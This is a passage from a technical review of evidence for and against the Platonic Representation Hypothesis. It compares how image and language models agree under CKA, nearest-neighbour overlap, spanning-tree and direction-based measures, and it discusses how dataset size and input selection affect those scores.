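In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, they also found a CKA trend of 0.70 when they limited the largest activation values and scaled each activation vector to length one, as Huh and colleagues had. With scaling alone, the trend was −1.00. The trend in neighbour overlap changed about as much, from 0.84 to −0.92. This is a problem for both sides, because even neighbour overlap, which holds up after calibration, can show opposite trends depending on how researchers prepare the data.

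### Coarse and fine agreement

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question the second inference by drawing neighbours from a larger set of inputs. With only 1,024 pictures, an input may have the same nearest neighbour in two models because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, an image network might match a car to one in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. The table gives the neighbour overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B.

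| Collection searched | Ten neighbours | One neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop is not inevitable. But when the researchers set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the overlap between image and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. In a collection of a million, the advantage of stronger language models likewise disappeared with ten neighbours and returned with 1% of the collection.

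Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to scale, since an input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer among 15 million inputs than among 1,024. In their own test, they increased a collection of photographs from 256 to 16,384. The median overlap between two models' sets of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 when one was an image model and the other a language model. It fell more slowly for pairs of image networks and hardly at all for language models that differed only in their random seed.

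These accounts are compatible, because Koepke and colleagues also say that a fixed number of neighbours tests finer detail in a larger collection. The dispute is about how much detail the hypothesis requires. An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million inputs is about 12,000 times the chance level, which is clear evidence of some shared structure. But identical representations would agree at every scale, so the result counts against the claim that image and language models already share one representation. It also affects the Aristotelian version, because the "local" agreement that survived calibration used ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1%, and is therefore agreement on fairly broad groups of inputs.

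Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet pictures with long written descriptions to test whether missing detail in captions explains the gap between image and language models. The CKA between image and language models reached 83% to 92% of the level between image networks. RSA, which here compared the full ranking of distances, reached only 51% to 58%. The models agree mainly in the high-variance directions, which dominate CKA. The RSA score was 0.75 when the researchers kept only each model's three leading directions, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Longer descriptions stopped helping after 100 to 250 words, so missing detail does not seem to explain the whole gap.

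The same study tested the fourth inference with 55 language models, including many released after 2024. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models departed from the earlier trend, and their agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. The line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less well than the newer models' average would have. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the old trend continued in part (R² of 0.30 and 0.49). The image networks were all versions of DINOv2, so they could be what limited agreement, and improving both kinds of model together might still raise it.

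### Neighbours, distances and directions

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap uses only nearby inputs, and it measures which inputs are close but not how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences. For a global measure that ignores exact distances, it uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

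After calibration, all 204 pairs of image and language models shared more links than chance would predict, and larger models generally shared more. The researchers then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the models agree on its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)|/τ)

where they first put the lengths on a common scale, and τ here sets how much disagreement to tolerate. A length that is 10% greater in one model has a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01. The average scores fell to about 84%, 37% and 6% of their unweighted values. Some fall was certain, because the weights can only lower a score. A more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

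The evidence for the global part is weaker than it looks, because comparing minimum spanning trees mostly repeats the result for nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues point out that such a tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their comparisons, these links made up about 88% of those that two models shared. The remaining links, which connect separate groups of neighbours, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but they showed no reliable trend with model size.

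They also checked whether the models rank all distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them. Allowing any stretching that preserves the order explained almost none of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit, so the models differ in the ranking of distances as well as their sizes.

Shang and colleagues defend the hypothesis by comparing the directions between concepts, representing each concept by the average of its members. They whitened each model's representations, rotated one model's onto the other's, and tested whether, for example, the step from "cat" to "dog" points the same way in both. The mean cosine between directions was 0.73 for two image networks, 0.91 for two language models and 0.49 for an image network and a language model, compared with nearly zero for untrained networks. The positions of the concepts agreed less well, at 0.41, 0.36 and 0.25 respectively.

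Directions are not as different from positions as this gap suggests. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the centred activations of two models for input i, then

Σᵢⱼ ⟨aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ⟩ = 2n Σᵢ ⟨aᵢ, bᵢ⟩

and the squared lengths obey the same rule. Over a whole dataset, agreement in direction is therefore nearly the same as agreement in centred position, which Procrustes similarity already measures. Shang and colleagues added each model's mean back before comparing positions, and this probably accounts for much of the gap. Averaging over each concept's members also helped, since the cosines for single inputs were 0.18 to 0.28 lower. The cosines are still good evidence that pairs of trained models share a good deal of linear structure at the level of concepts, including across images and text. They don't show that the same structure is common to all 44 models.

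### Which inputs produce the agreement?

All these scores average over inputs, but Hosseini and colleagues found that agreement between image and language models depends heavily on which pictures are included. They used four vision transformers (a masked autoencoder, DINOv2, CLIP and a fine-tuned CLIP) and scored each of the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures by its dispersion, the models' average distance from their GPA consensus.

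They then selected pictures with low dispersion, high dispersion or a random mixture, and used the version of CKA restricted to ten nearest neighbours to compare each image network with 12 language models that processed the captions. For all four image networks, agreement was highest on the low-dispersion pictures. For DINOv2 and the fine-tuned CLIP, it was up to twice as high as on the other sets.

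In a second test, removing the quarter of the pictures with the highest dispersion raised agreement in every pairing of an image network with a language model, and removing the quarter with the lowest dispersion reduced it.

We would expect this if most capable models represent the content of some pictures in a similar way, and it fits a version of the hypothesis in which convergence depends on the input. But the shared content could be quite coarse. Saha and colleagues found that image networks agree most on clear examples of a category, and a caption is likely to name that category. Dispersion is also a distance rather than an angle, so a picture that produces small activations can have low dispersion even if the models represent it in different directions.

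The experiment used only one large network of each type, so it does not test whether agreement grows with capability. Two of the four networks were versions of CLIP, whose training uses captions, so language had already influenced the consensus that the researchers used to predict agreement with language models. Repeating the analysis with networks trained without captions would show whether agreement within vision alone predicts agreement with language.
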